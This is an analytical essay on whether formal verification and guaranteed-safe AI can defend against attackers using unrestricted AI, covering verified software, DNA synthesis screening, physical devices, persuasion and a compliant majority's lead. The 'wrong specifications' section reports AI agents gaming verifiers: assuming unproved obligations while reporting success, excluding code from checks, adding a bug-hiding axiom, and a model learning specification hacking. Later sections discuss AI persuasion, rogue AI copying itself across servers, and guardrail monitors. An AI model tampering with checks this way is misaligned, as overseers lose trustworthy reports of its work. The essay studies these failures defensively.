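Verified programs still need changes, and each change can break the proof. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich altered xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, and checking the whole development took about 81 minutes. For a program of this size, verification would add less than a day to an urgent update. Installation would still be the slowest step. In August 2024, Omohundro pointed to a Politico report that hackers had found vulnerabilities in American voting machines too late to fix them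 before the election.

Installing updates faster is also risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million devices, including some at hospitals and airlines. A proof that an update could not crash the machine might persuade operators to install it sooner, if they trusted the specification.

Verified code could also help by making individual steps of a long attack harder. One attack in the UK AI Security Institute's tests had 32 steps. If every step were necessary, an AI with a 99 per cent chance of completing each one would complete the whole attack 72 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it would succeed 19 per cent of the time.

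Long attacks therefore favour defenders, but less so as AI becomes more reliable. Low success rates also offer little protection if attempts are cheap. With GLM-5.2, at $46 per attempt, twenty independent attempts would cost about $920. At the lower success rate, they would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if the earlier attempts went unnoticed. Active defenders should make real networks harder to attack than the simulated ones, which had none.

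But if one necessary step passed through a verified component that the attacker could not get around, every attempt would fail. The kernel on the HACMS helicopter was such a barrier. A few verified barriers inside a network may therefore protect its most important machines better than many verified programs at its edge.

### When only part of a network is verified

Suppose that a network has 100 entry points, such as web servers, email programs and remote connections. Each has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can exploit. Assume that attackers never breach a verified entry point, and that the others fail independently of one another. If defenders have verified v of them, the chance that the attacker gets in is:

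1 − 0.95^(100 − v)

| Entry points verified | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 90 | 40% |
| 99 | 5% |
| 100 | 0% |

Verifying the first fifty entry points lowers the risk by only about 7 percentage points, while verifying the last ten lowers it by 40, so defenders with limited resources would do better to fully verify one network than to partly verify several. Suppose two networks have 50 entry points each and defenders can verify only 50 in all. Dividing the work equally leaves each network with a 72 per cent chance of a breach. Concentrating it on one network leaves that network safe and the other with a 92 per cent chance of one.

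The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If attackers could breach each verified entry point 0.1 per cent of the time, the risk with 99 verified would be 14 per cent instead of 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, the risk would be 65 per cent. A large network therefore benefits fully only if proof is almost perfectly reliable in practice.

The second assumption could make the estimated risk too high or too low. If the last ten unverified entry points all ran the same program, they might either all have the same flaw or all be free of it, and the risk would be 5 per cent instead of 40. But an attacker who found that flaw could use it against every other network running the program.

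Defenders will also probably verify new software first and put off the old machines that are hardest to replace, so the entry points left until last are unlikely to be a random selection. If ten of 100 entry points remain unverified and each has a 20 per cent chance of being exploitable, the attacker still has an 89 per cent chance of getting in.

### Wrong specifications

A program can meet its specification and still be insecure. Philipp's agents wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, and swapped two items in the formula that produces the encryption keys. Every proof obligation passed because none concerned that formula. The handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used open-source program, also appeared to succeed. Philipp discovered the mistake only when OpenSSH could not decrypt the first encrypted message.

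In another case, the agents wrote an encoding routine that worked for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but not for the larger ones. Again the proofs passed, but standard test data exposed the error. Programs can also leak secrets through the time they take to run, a risk that an ordinary proof of correctness does not cover. Philipp concludes that reliability comes from combining proofs with tests, trials against independent software and human review.

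An AI may exploit a weak specification without anyone intending it to. Tan trained a model by rewarding it whenever a verifier accepted its programs, and the model's score rose from 2 to 58 per cent. Much of the improvement was what he calls specification hacking, in which the model learned to satisfy badly written specifications without solving the intended problems. After he removed the vulnerable tasks and changed the training method, the success rate rose only from 10 to 31 per cent.

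Agents have also tampered with proofs. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After he banned this, agents began excluding sections of code from verification. An agent working on xv6 added an axiom that concealed a real bug. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found that their crash-recovery theorem was empty for a time because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that they had not read in full.

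A checker that rejects new axioms stops the first kind of cheating, but people still have to judge whether the final theorem is the right one. For xv6's theorem about what appears on the screen, they must read about 4,600 lines of definitions and trust another 21,000 lines that describe the processor. Together, these are almost four times as long as the kernel. Other programs can reuse the processor description, but this example shows that a specification can be too long to check at a glance.

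AI can also help write specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues started with specifications that experts had reviewed, and used software and agents to translate them into a form that their verifier accepted. They found no errors in the translations, but for 138 of them they relied on reviewing samples of similar translations. A capable AI that was trying to deceive its users could do so more easily in a specification that nobody had read.

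In the discussion of the 2024 post, Omohundro argued that attackers with AI would probably exploit any rules that nobody had proved robust. He wanted people to start working out which classes of attack the rules must withstand. A commenter with experience in cryptography doubted that this was feasible soon, because cryptographers had taken decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler.

The threat is a good reason to begin, but it does not answer the commenter's doubt. Omohundro gave a better reply to another reader, who observed that even with a proof, people can still dispute whether it proves the right thing. He agreed and said that every security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. The post also proposes a shared library of safety specifications that people would continually test for gaps. This would help most with standard components such as encryption, where thousands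 of products could use the same specification. Someone would still have to describe what custom software, such as a hospital's own booking system, should do.

Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several companies are building AI to verify software, and that specifications remain the main difficulty for them too. Even with a specification, designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use the program.

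### Faults below and around the proof

A proof about software also assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. The rowhammer attack, which changes one memory cell by rapidly switching its neighbours, breaks that assumption. In the discussion, Omohundro gave a second example, the Sinkclose flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006. An attacker who already has deep access can use it to plant software that is almost impossible to remove, so the owner may have to throw the computer away.

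Omohundro proposes extending the proofs to the physics of the hardware. A model of a memory chip would include its electromagnetic behaviour, and could be used to identify every dangerous pattern of use. AI would then translate programs into equivalent ones that provably avoid those patterns. This would protect against known physical effects, but not against any that the model left out. It could work on existing chips if the verified machine ran only translated programs. Omohundro accepts that attackers may exploit a deeper level of physics than the engineers modelled, and says that the models must therefore include possible failures of their own assumptions. He also accepts that this will not be easy and that time is probably short.

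While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the official formal description of the processor. They also found that the kernel ran properly only because the simulator used to test it started in a different mode from the one the standard requires. Careful proof exposed both errors, which supports Omohundro's case for modelling hardware in detail. But a team proving a less demanding theorem could have finished its proof without noticing either error.

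Attackers can also deceive the people who operate a system. If an employee gives away a password, verified software will correctly admit whoever types it in.

Omohundro replies that only AI defences can keep up with large numbers of AI-driven deceptions, and that those defences need rules people have proved robust. Some useful rules are easy to state. For example, a bank could prove that its software never sends a large payment without approval from two separate hardware keys. An attacker would have to deceive two people or steal both keys. If each deception independently had a 20 per cent chance of working, both would work only 4 per cent of the time. The proof couldn't guarantee that either person had understood what they were approving.

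### Old equipment and slow adoption

One commenter accepted that AI could automate most of the proving, but thought that replacing the world's infrastructure would still take at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. People would have to change how they work, and much of the old equipment would have to be physically replaced. Omohundro answered that AI would do most of the work, and that programmers would only need to realise that formal verification mattered and ask an AI to do it, without learning it themselves.

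Events since 2024 support him on the first point. Agents wrote almost all of the proofs described here, and Philipp wrote none of the code or proofs in his collection. There is much less evidence on the second. Verified code still protects a narrow set of critical components, according to Tan, and the software around them has no proofs.

Making proofs easier to produce also does little for a factory controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business, or a medical device that nobody can update. Operators could put a verified gateway in front of such a machine that lets through only a short list of permitted commands. The old flaws would remain, but an attacker on the network could reach only those that a permitted command could trigger. An engineer who plugged an infected laptop directly into the machine would bypass the gateway.

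Omohundro suspected that people would not adopt verification widely until AI had caused disasters. He and Goldhaber therefore wanted detailed plans ready, so that governments could act quickly when the public demanded protection. This is a reasonable strategy for attacks a country can recover from, such as a power cut lasting several days. But it means the first serious attack will hit mostly unverified systems. By then, the defectors' AI may also have improved, while old equipment will take as long to replace as it does now.

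## Hardening biology, physical systems and human judgement

Verified software protects computers, but a pandemic starts with a biological virus, and an attacker may only need someone to open a door to get into a power station. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to cover these threats too, but their bioterrorism scenario shows that this would require a lot from other people.

### Proofs along the path of an attack

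The scenario, in which terrorists use AI to release an engineered virus, comes from a survey of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would require a proof at six points. How much each proof helps depends on whether the attackers have their own unrestricted AI and whether every supplier takes part.

| Where the plan demands a proof | If attackers run unrestricted AI | If one supplier stays out |
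|---|---|---|
| Design software | Fails | Fails |
| Data-centre chips | Fails | Fails |
| Chip factories | Too late to matter | Fails for future chips |
| DNA synthesis machines | Holds | Fails for that supplier's customers |
| Drones | Holds for certified drones | Fails |
| Social media accounts | Holds if impersonation is hard | Fails on that platform |

The first three checks do not help against a group that already has unrestricted AI. The last two add little in this case, because a contagious virus spreads from person to person without drones and the social media campaign begins after the release. Defence therefore depends almost entirely on the check on DNA synthesis.

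At that stage, Tegmark and Omohundro would use a "provable contract", secure hardware that checks a condition before it lets a machine act. The synthesiser would refuse any sequence that came without a valid proof of safety. Better AI would not help the attackers get past a sound check, but even if 49 of 50 suppliers installed the hardware, the attackers could look for the fiftieth and make the virus there.

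That supplier may be hard to find, may refuse strangers or may be in a country that inspects its exports, so partial participation still hinders amateurs. It hinders states much less, since they can build their own machines. The attackers in the scenario also have to hire a laboratory, whose staff might become suspicious. The plan has no proof for this step, and the attackers' AI could help them invent a convincing story.

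### Can anyone prove a sequence harmless?

Before a synthesiser can be set to require a proof, somebody has to decide what the proof must show. Tegmark and Omohundro want designs to be provably safe for humans. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds called this "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says that about 40 per cent of the RNA in the human body is still unknown, and that a proof would require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. Andrew Dickson similarly thinks that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

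Ammann replies that this is necessary only for a precise prediction, such as how often an infected person will cough. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect anyone, she would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. She would then model a tiny patch of cell membrane to check whether any pair could let the virus in, and the virus would count as harmless if none could.

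Let D be the set of dangerous sequences and R the set that the rule rejects. With perfect knowledge of biology, R could equal D. The less biologists know, the larger R has to be, but the rule is safe as long as R includes every sequence in D, even if it also includes many harmless ones.

This answers Dickson well, because it reduces the problem from a whole body to a patch of membrane, but it is less effective against Hatfield-Dodds's objection. Software can often predict how two proteins will interact, but a proof requires a reliable limit on how wrong the prediction could be, and nobody can yet supply one for proteins in general. The rule would also have to allow for differences between people's cells.

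The rule also covers only one kind of harm. Cholera bacteria poison people from inside the gut without invading their cells. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a comparison of proteins alone would be incomplete. A disease of wheat or cattle could cause a famine without infecting people. Biologists could widen the rule to include such cases, but each addition makes R larger. Ammann's suggestion to test whatever a user could assemble on a laboratory bench is sensible, but it also makes R larger because it covers far more than the sequence ordered.

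A large R creates a lot of review work. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and the rule rejects all ten along with 5 per cent of the harmless orders. It would then reject about 50,000 harmless orders, or 5,000 for each dangerous one. If a specialist needed an hour to review each rejection, the reviews would occupy about 28 specialists full time.

An industry could afford that. The rule would be a greater burden on some kinds of research, because many gene therapies work by entering human cells, which is what the rule screens for. Ammann accepts that it would block some helpful gene therapies and useful drugs. Reviewers could grant exceptions, but safety would then depend on their judgement as well as on the proof.

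In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Hatfield-Dodds challenged readers to specify safety for a biology laboratory in a way that blocks unsafe outcomes but not the research of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on genetic engineering and pandemic defences. This is hard because a vaccine developer and a terrorist may want the same material. A rule about genetic sequences cannot distinguish between them, so a workable specification would also have to cover who receives the material and how they store it.

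Ammann proposes a second stage that might make the rule less restrictive. Researchers would look for an antibody to neutralise each potentially dangerous protein, and machines would refuse to make a protein only if no antibody could be found for it. Hospitals could produce the antibodies on demand, and a monitoring network would search environmental samples for the threats. Ammann calls this a "civilisational immune system" and says it is too hard for current technology.

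The machine would now make some dangerous sequences on the assumption that a remedy exists, so safety would depend on whether the antibody worked in patients and whether hospitals could make enough of it in time. The database of threats would also be valuable to an attacker, so its owners would have to guard it as carefully as a pathogen collection.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more modest goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification could be a list, and the proof would show that the machine rejects every order that matches an entry. This is much closer to an ordinary software proof, but it would not show that the list contains everything dangerous.

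### What screening catches

Many companies that make DNA to order already compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, although without formal proofs. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do both. The consortium has long said that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. This figure measures capacity, so it does not show how many suppliers are outside the consortium, and an attacker needs only one of them.

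A list of dangerous sequences is most useful if new threats resemble the sequences on it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer, and checked whether screening software would recognise them. The existing tools missed many. After the developers updated them, the tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants judged most likely to still work.

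The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous. The quick repair is encouraging, but a supplier without it would still have the old weakness. A customer rejected by one supplier could also try another, so suppliers need to share information about suspicious orders as well as screen them.

A mathematical proof that the original screening software met its specification would not have exposed this problem. The essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), by an advocate of formal verification, distinguishes two ways a system can fail. Either the program does not do what its specification requires, or the specification does not describe what people need. A proof rules out only the first. The tools in the *Science* study failed in the second way, because their definition of a dangerous sequence was too narrow.

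Obtaining DNA is only one step towards making a pathogen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. The participants then attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

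About 5 per cent of the AI group (four people) completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group (five people). With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

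The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is weak evidence about later models and about trained biologists, who can already do the practical work and might use AI for other parts of the problem. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. For now, lack of practical skill probably keeps s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, low for most individuals. Defenders should not count on this lasting as AI becomes better at teaching laboratory work.

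### Defences that need no proof

Some defences against pandemics work even if no one can specify which sequences are dangerous. They also work against natural diseases, and a country can install many of them without foreign suppliers' cooperation.

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps, for example, can reduce the amount of virus that people breathe in indoors. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to 243 new cases in the fifth round of infection. Cutting transmission by 60 per cent lowers that number to between two and three. With a 70 per cent cut, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. Cleaner air alone would be unlikely to cut transmission that much, since people also infect each other at close range and at home, but it would reduce the further cut needed from masks, tests and isolation.

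Early detection makes these measures more effective. Laboratories can search waste water or patient samples for unfamiliar genetic material that is becoming more common. If cases double every four days, finding an outbreak twelve days earlier means responding when it is an eighth of the size. The benefit is smaller for a disease that spreads for months before anyone becomes ill, unless laboratories can recognise it from its genetic material alone.

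Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, although researchers had designed one of them within days. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time. An AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore help much less than trials planned in advance and factories that could switch quickly to a new vaccine.

These measures reduce the deaths from a release but don't prevent one, so they matter to the claim that one defector is enough. Bostrom's example of a pathogen that kills billions after one release assumes that nothing interrupts its spread. A society with clean air, early warning and rapid vaccine production could survive some pathogens that would devastate a society without them, but nobody knows whether it could survive the worst pathogen that AI might help someone design.

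### Proofs about machines

Machines are easier to model than living things, and engineers don't have to understand everything about them. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it with three imaginary springs, and the robot could still beat most human players. But the approximation's error had no proven limit, so a proof based on it would be unreliable. Ammann suggests switching to a backup controller whenever monitoring reveals a mismatch with the model.

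She also describes a design in which the advanced controller doesn't need a safety proof of its own. A simpler controller, which engineers can verify, is always ready to take over. At each step, a checker tests whether the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety if the advanced one carried on a little longer. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Suppose, for example, that a drone is flying towards a crowd at 10 metres per second and the simple controller can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 metres to stop. If the checker acts every half second and looks two steps ahead, the drone could travel another 10 metres during that second. The simple controller must therefore take over when the crowd is 20 metres away. The proof only has to cover braking, even if an inscrutable neural network chooses the route.

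This would help against an attacker who hacked the advanced controller, but not against one who weakened the brakes or falsified the distance to the crowd. Omohundro raises a similar problem with steel beams. Engineers know how much load a sound beam can carry, but an adversary might interfere with its manufacture so that it breaks under less. A proof that assumes a sound beam would then not apply to the one in the building.

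Tegmark and Omohundro want devices to detect tampering and respond by erasing their cryptographic keys. In some laboratories, the device might also destroy dangerous samples before a thief could take them. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could trigger this response on purpose. A false alarm might destroy samples that vaccine researchers need, or disable the controls of a power station. Engineers would therefore have to prove that tampering always triggers the response and that nothing else does. These goals conflict, because making the sensors more sensitive catches more tampering but also causes more false alarms.

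Even a perfect safety proof for drones applies only to drones that carry it. It can prevent a defector from hijacking a delivery company's fleet, but not from building a drone out of ordinary parts. Physical hardening is most useful when the attacker needs equipment that belongs to someone else, as is generally the case with nuclear weapons and power grids. It is less useful against much smaller weapons, because attackers may be able to make or buy everything themselves.

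### A bet on an unpickable lock

In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed testing physical proofs on a small scale with a mechanical lock that provably could not be picked. Engineers would model both the lock and the methods of picking it, then search for a design that resisted all of those methods. Hatfield-Dodds called the idea "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail because the lock could not be designed, could not be manufactured or could be picked.

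Omohundro declined to bet, saying that he was arguing for what people should do and not predicting that they would do it. Goldhaber accepted, putting up $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds. They agreed on these terms in the comments:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist.
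- If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that are secure against picking, and the people attacking it must be able to study it in advance.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the lock, or if no expert makes a credible attempt, each man gives half his stake to charity.

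The bet made financial sense for Goldhaber only if his chance of winning was above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. He later said his estimate of that chance had fallen below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical engineering to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. The bet was still unresolved in July 2026, and no qualifying lock has come to light since. The first deadline is at the end of December.

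If Goldhaber loses because nobody built the lock, the result will be evidence about how few people work on physical proofs, not about whether such proofs are possible. That shortage still matters for a verified-only regime, because Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would require proofs for synthesis machines, drones and sensors, which are all more complicated than a lock. If no team has taken on a project as small as the lock in two years, proofs for these devices are unlikely soon without much more money.

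Picking was also hard to define. One commenter asked whether a custom device that opened the lock in a surprising way without damaging it would count. Another said that any specification would have unforeseen holes, and that an arbiter should judge whether the chosen definition was adequate. They appointed a member of the team that runs LessWrong, the website where the discussion took place.

If a lock has only a thousand possible keys, a burglar who spends half a minute on each can try them all in a little over eight hours. This would work even if a proof correctly showed that the mechanism reveals nothing except whether a key fits. To prevent it, the designers would need many more possible keys or a way to limit attempts.

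An ordinary lock shows how attackers exploit such gaps. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a lock that its maker advertised as unpickable and sent to enthusiasts. One enthusiast inserted a blank key, turned it gently and filed away the places where the pins had left marks. The maker had anticipated this method and added a plastic pin to defeat it, but the lock opened after more than an hour of filing. The lock had no formal proof and is not part of the bet, but a proof that modelled only rigid pins would not have ruled out this attack if the real plastic bent or broke.

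Omohundro's preferred lock design would separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that touching the first reveals nothing about the second. This is promising because it removes the information that most lockpickers use, instead of blocking their methods one by one. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* is more pessimistic about engineering proofs in general, arguing that a sufficiently determined optimiser could exploit even the specifications used in mechanical engineering. It favours treating proofs as one of several defences, while Omohundro told its author that he would rather close the gap between the specification and the world.

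### Persuasion

Attackers may not need to break a technical safeguard if they can persuade someone to let them past it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and warn that small groups with dangerous powers would become targets.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, provides evidence for the first of these methods. AI persuaded people more effectively than debating champions did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money, which is better evidence of persuasion than a change in their stated beliefs.

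But giving money is legal and usually costs the donor little. An engineer who opens a circuit breaker against the rules may lose their job or go to prison, and has probably been trained to recognise deception. The study therefore shows that a defector with a capable model might no longer need a skilled human manipulator, but not how often AI could persuade such an engineer.

Safe persuasion has no accepted specification. An AI could obey a rule against false statements and still mislead people with carefully selected facts, while a rule against changing people's minds would prohibit good medical advice. Ammann excludes chatbots from her approach and says it is less suited to problems that depend on individual behaviour, unless that behaviour averages out across a large group.

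Electricity demand averages out across households. If each of a million households independently has a 1 per cent chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, about 10,000 will be doing so, and the true number will almost always be within 300 of that. A grid operator can therefore model total demand reliably without predicting what any one household will do. But an attacker needs to deceive only one person. If 100 engineers can each open the breaker, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being deceived, the chance that at least one is deceived is 63 per cent.

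A specification for persuasion would also bind only compliant AI, so defenders have to limit what a persuaded person can do. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that allows a dangerous action only when conditions fixed in advance are met. People can defeat such controls through carelessness as well as deception. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a report that, for fifteen years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros.

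Someone must also be able to change the conditions, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a formal voting procedure. Suppose a change needs the approval of five out of nine officials, and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of deceiving each of them. If the officials judge independently, the attacker gets at least five votes only about 2 per cent of the time. But if all nine rely on the same forged intelligence report, which convinces either all of them or none, the chance rises to 20 per cent. A compulsory delay before the change took effect would give people outside the group time to check the report.

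## Using compliant AI to detect and stop defectors

Hardening makes each attack less likely to succeed, but the attacker can try again with a better model. Compliant actors could also use their own AI to spot attacks in progress, trace them and shut them down. They would probably begin with most of the world's chips, money and researchers, and a well-known argument is that such a majority can keep its position.

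### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses an argument by Jessica Taylor about a world where unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control the rest. If the humans are divided into 99 equal groups, each has as many resources as the AI. If every group can also gain influence as effectively as the AI, all hundred parties should do equally well, and humans should end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

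The argument's premise is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much. Christiano adds that the influence must be flexible, so people can decide later what to do with it.

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. The proof doesn't identify the best way to play. Similarly, the humans in Christiano's argument don't need to know the best strategy in advance if they can do whatever the AI does.

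With defectors in place of the unaligned AI, the argument implies that a compliant majority would keep its share of wealth and power. This requires several conditions:

- Knowledge: compliant actors can discover or work out the defectors' strategy in time to copy it.
- Freedom of action: no rule stops them from doing something equivalent.
- Speed: they can copy the strategy before the defectors have gained a lasting advantage from it.
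- Competence: their AI is as good as the defectors' at all the work involved.
- Purpose: they use their resources to keep their influence.
- A contest over shares: the defectors want influence for themselves, and would not be satisfied with destroying everyone else's.

A verification requirement weakens the second, third and fourth of these. A defector might fund its growth through fraud or take over other people's computers. A compliant company could look for a legal equivalent, but it might earn less. If the defector's AI changes tactics every day and the compliant AI needs a week to verify each change, the compliant AI will always be behind. Where nobody can write a specification, as in negotiation, politics or open-ended research, compliant actors would have to rely on people or on weaker AI.

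The researcher Wei Dai raised a related problem in a comment on Christiano's post. Corrigible AI respects its users' wishes and lets them correct it, but users make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goals without such limits. Some of a rival's strategies may also be too complex for users to understand, and therefore to copy.

Christiano replied that users could give broad instructions. Instead of telling an AI to start a car company, they could tell it to acquire flexible influence for them to use as they wanted. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary AI, but nobody has a formal specification of flexible influence, so a verified-only regime would push users back towards narrow instructions, where Wei Dai's objection is strongest.

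Christiano worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. The regime would make this mistake less likely by forbidding compliant actors from running untrusted AI.

Whether the last condition holds depends on who the defectors are. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is not competing for a share of anything, and a government could not protect its people by releasing one too. Christiano's argument is therefore relevant to whether compliant actors would gradually lose ground to defectors, but it offers little reassurance about a sudden catastrophe.

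### How long a lead lasts

A simple model shows how fast the compliant majority could lose its position if it cannot copy everything. Suppose it starts with R times the defectors' resources, and the defectors' resources grow faster by δ a year, measured as a continuous rate. After t years, the ratio between the two is R × e^(−δt). They draw level after

ln(R) / δ years.

If R is 99, the defectors catch up in about 9.2 years when δ is 0.5, and in 2.3 years when δ is 2. Their share of the total grows like this:

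| Years | Defectors' share if δ = 0.5 | Defectors' share if δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 7% |
| 2 | 3% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 80% |
| 5 | 11% | over 99% |
| 9 | 48% | over 99% |

At the slower rate, defectors would have only about 4 per cent after three years, and the regime might seem secure. By the time their share was obviously a problem, compliant actors would have lost much of the time they had to respond.

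The time defectors need to catch up grows with the logarithm of the initial lead, R, so doubling R adds only 1.4 years when δ is 0.5. Losing a large member changes that time far more. If an actor with 20 of the 99 compliant units defects on the first day, the ratio falls from 99 to less than 4, and the defectors catch up in under three years instead of nine.

δ depends on how fast the economy is growing. Suppose verification halves compliant actors' growth rate. In an economy growing by 3 per cent a year, δ would be about 0.015, and defectors would need three centuries to catch up. If unrestricted AI let its owners triple their resources every year, δ would be about 0.55, and defectors would catch up in a little over eight years. A safety tax that hardly matters in today's economy could therefore be decisive if AI made growth much faster.

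Even imperfect enforcement can offset the tax. If compliant actors remove defectors' resources at a continuous rate k, for example by seizing servers or freezing accounts, the rate at which defectors catch up falls from δ to δ − k. A k of 0.3 means removing about a quarter of defectors' resources each year. If δ is 0.5, this lengthens the time they need to catch up from nine years to 23. If k is at least as large as δ, they never catch up. Police could remove a criminal group's resources this way, but not those of a nuclear-armed state.

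The model may overestimate the threat from some defectors. It treats them as a single bloc, although they would also compete with one another. Those who rely on open-weight models and imported chips cannot outgrow their suppliers indefinitely. On the other hand, defectors may not need half of the world's resources to dominate it. If a quarter were enough, then at the slower rate they would reach it in seven years instead of 9.2.

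### Proposals for defensive AI

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, proposed that governments support a network of nonprofit laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. The laboratories would be in different countries, so that humanity would not depend on a single one that might lose control of its own AI system or fall into the wrong hands. They would keep some of their work secret, because attackers could use it to prepare.

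A verified-only regime relies on certificates that outsiders can check, which makes it hard to keep a defensive AI's specification secret. If the specification is public, an attacker can study it to learn what the AI does not look for. Zero-knowledge proofs could hide some of the details, but other governments would still have to agree on what the laboratories were proving.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes an AI that might suit such laboratories better than an autonomous agent. This "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. One part would produce theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. It could act as a guardrail for a more powerful agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance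 was too high.

This is close to what the regime requires, since the guardrail checks outputs before they take effect. But it can only block the actions of agents connected to it, and a defector would not connect one. Against defectors, a Scientist AI could estimate whether a pattern of network traffic was an attack, or suggest which defences to build, but someone else would have to act on its answers.

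Boaz Barak argues more generally in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the harm an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which is poor and isolated today but might have ruled the world two centuries ago with the weapons it has now. He is confident that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence as long as aligned ones have more resources. He expects the aligned systems to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare.

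Barak divides the world's computing power into what people use for attack, for defence and for everything else. Most compliant actors want to use AI to earn money, so they would devote only part of their computing power to defence. Suppose they have 99 units and defectors have one. If compliant actors use 5 per cent of theirs for defence and defectors use all of theirs for attack, the defenders' advantage is about 5 to 1. If verification halves what each unit achieves in defence, the advantage falls to 2.5 to 1. If attackers also get twice as much out of a unit as defenders do, it falls to about 1.2 to 1. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety at all times. On these figures, doubling that share would double the advantage.

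North Korea is weak evidence about defectors that are harder to deter, such as terrorist groups. Barak also argues that very large attacks are disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing them in many small ones. This is true of bombs but may not be true of contagious pathogens. His defence also requires aligned superintelligence, whereas Ammann's version of guaranteed-safe AI is limited to much less powerful systems.

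His case for detection is stronger. A user needs only one success to get past an AI's refusals, but has to avoid suspicion with every query to escape surveillance. If each query had a 1 per cent chance of exposing a plot, one that needed 300 queries would have a 95 per cent chance of discovery. Such surveillance works only if the plotters use somebody else's service. Nobody else can see the queries of defectors who run their own copy of a model, so defenders would have to look for other traces, such as chip purchases, DNA orders or unusual network traffic.

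If detection came too late, governments might have to fight an AI that had already spread. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered three options that one country could in principle carry out quickly on its own: disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, shutting down the global internet, or releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found none of them reliable and warned of catastrophic collateral damage.

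The options are so drastic because there may be no single machine to switch off. In an article on Vermeer's work, Vox pointed out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to any servers it could reach. Shutting down the internet would also cut defenders off from one another, while a defector with a private data centre could carry on.

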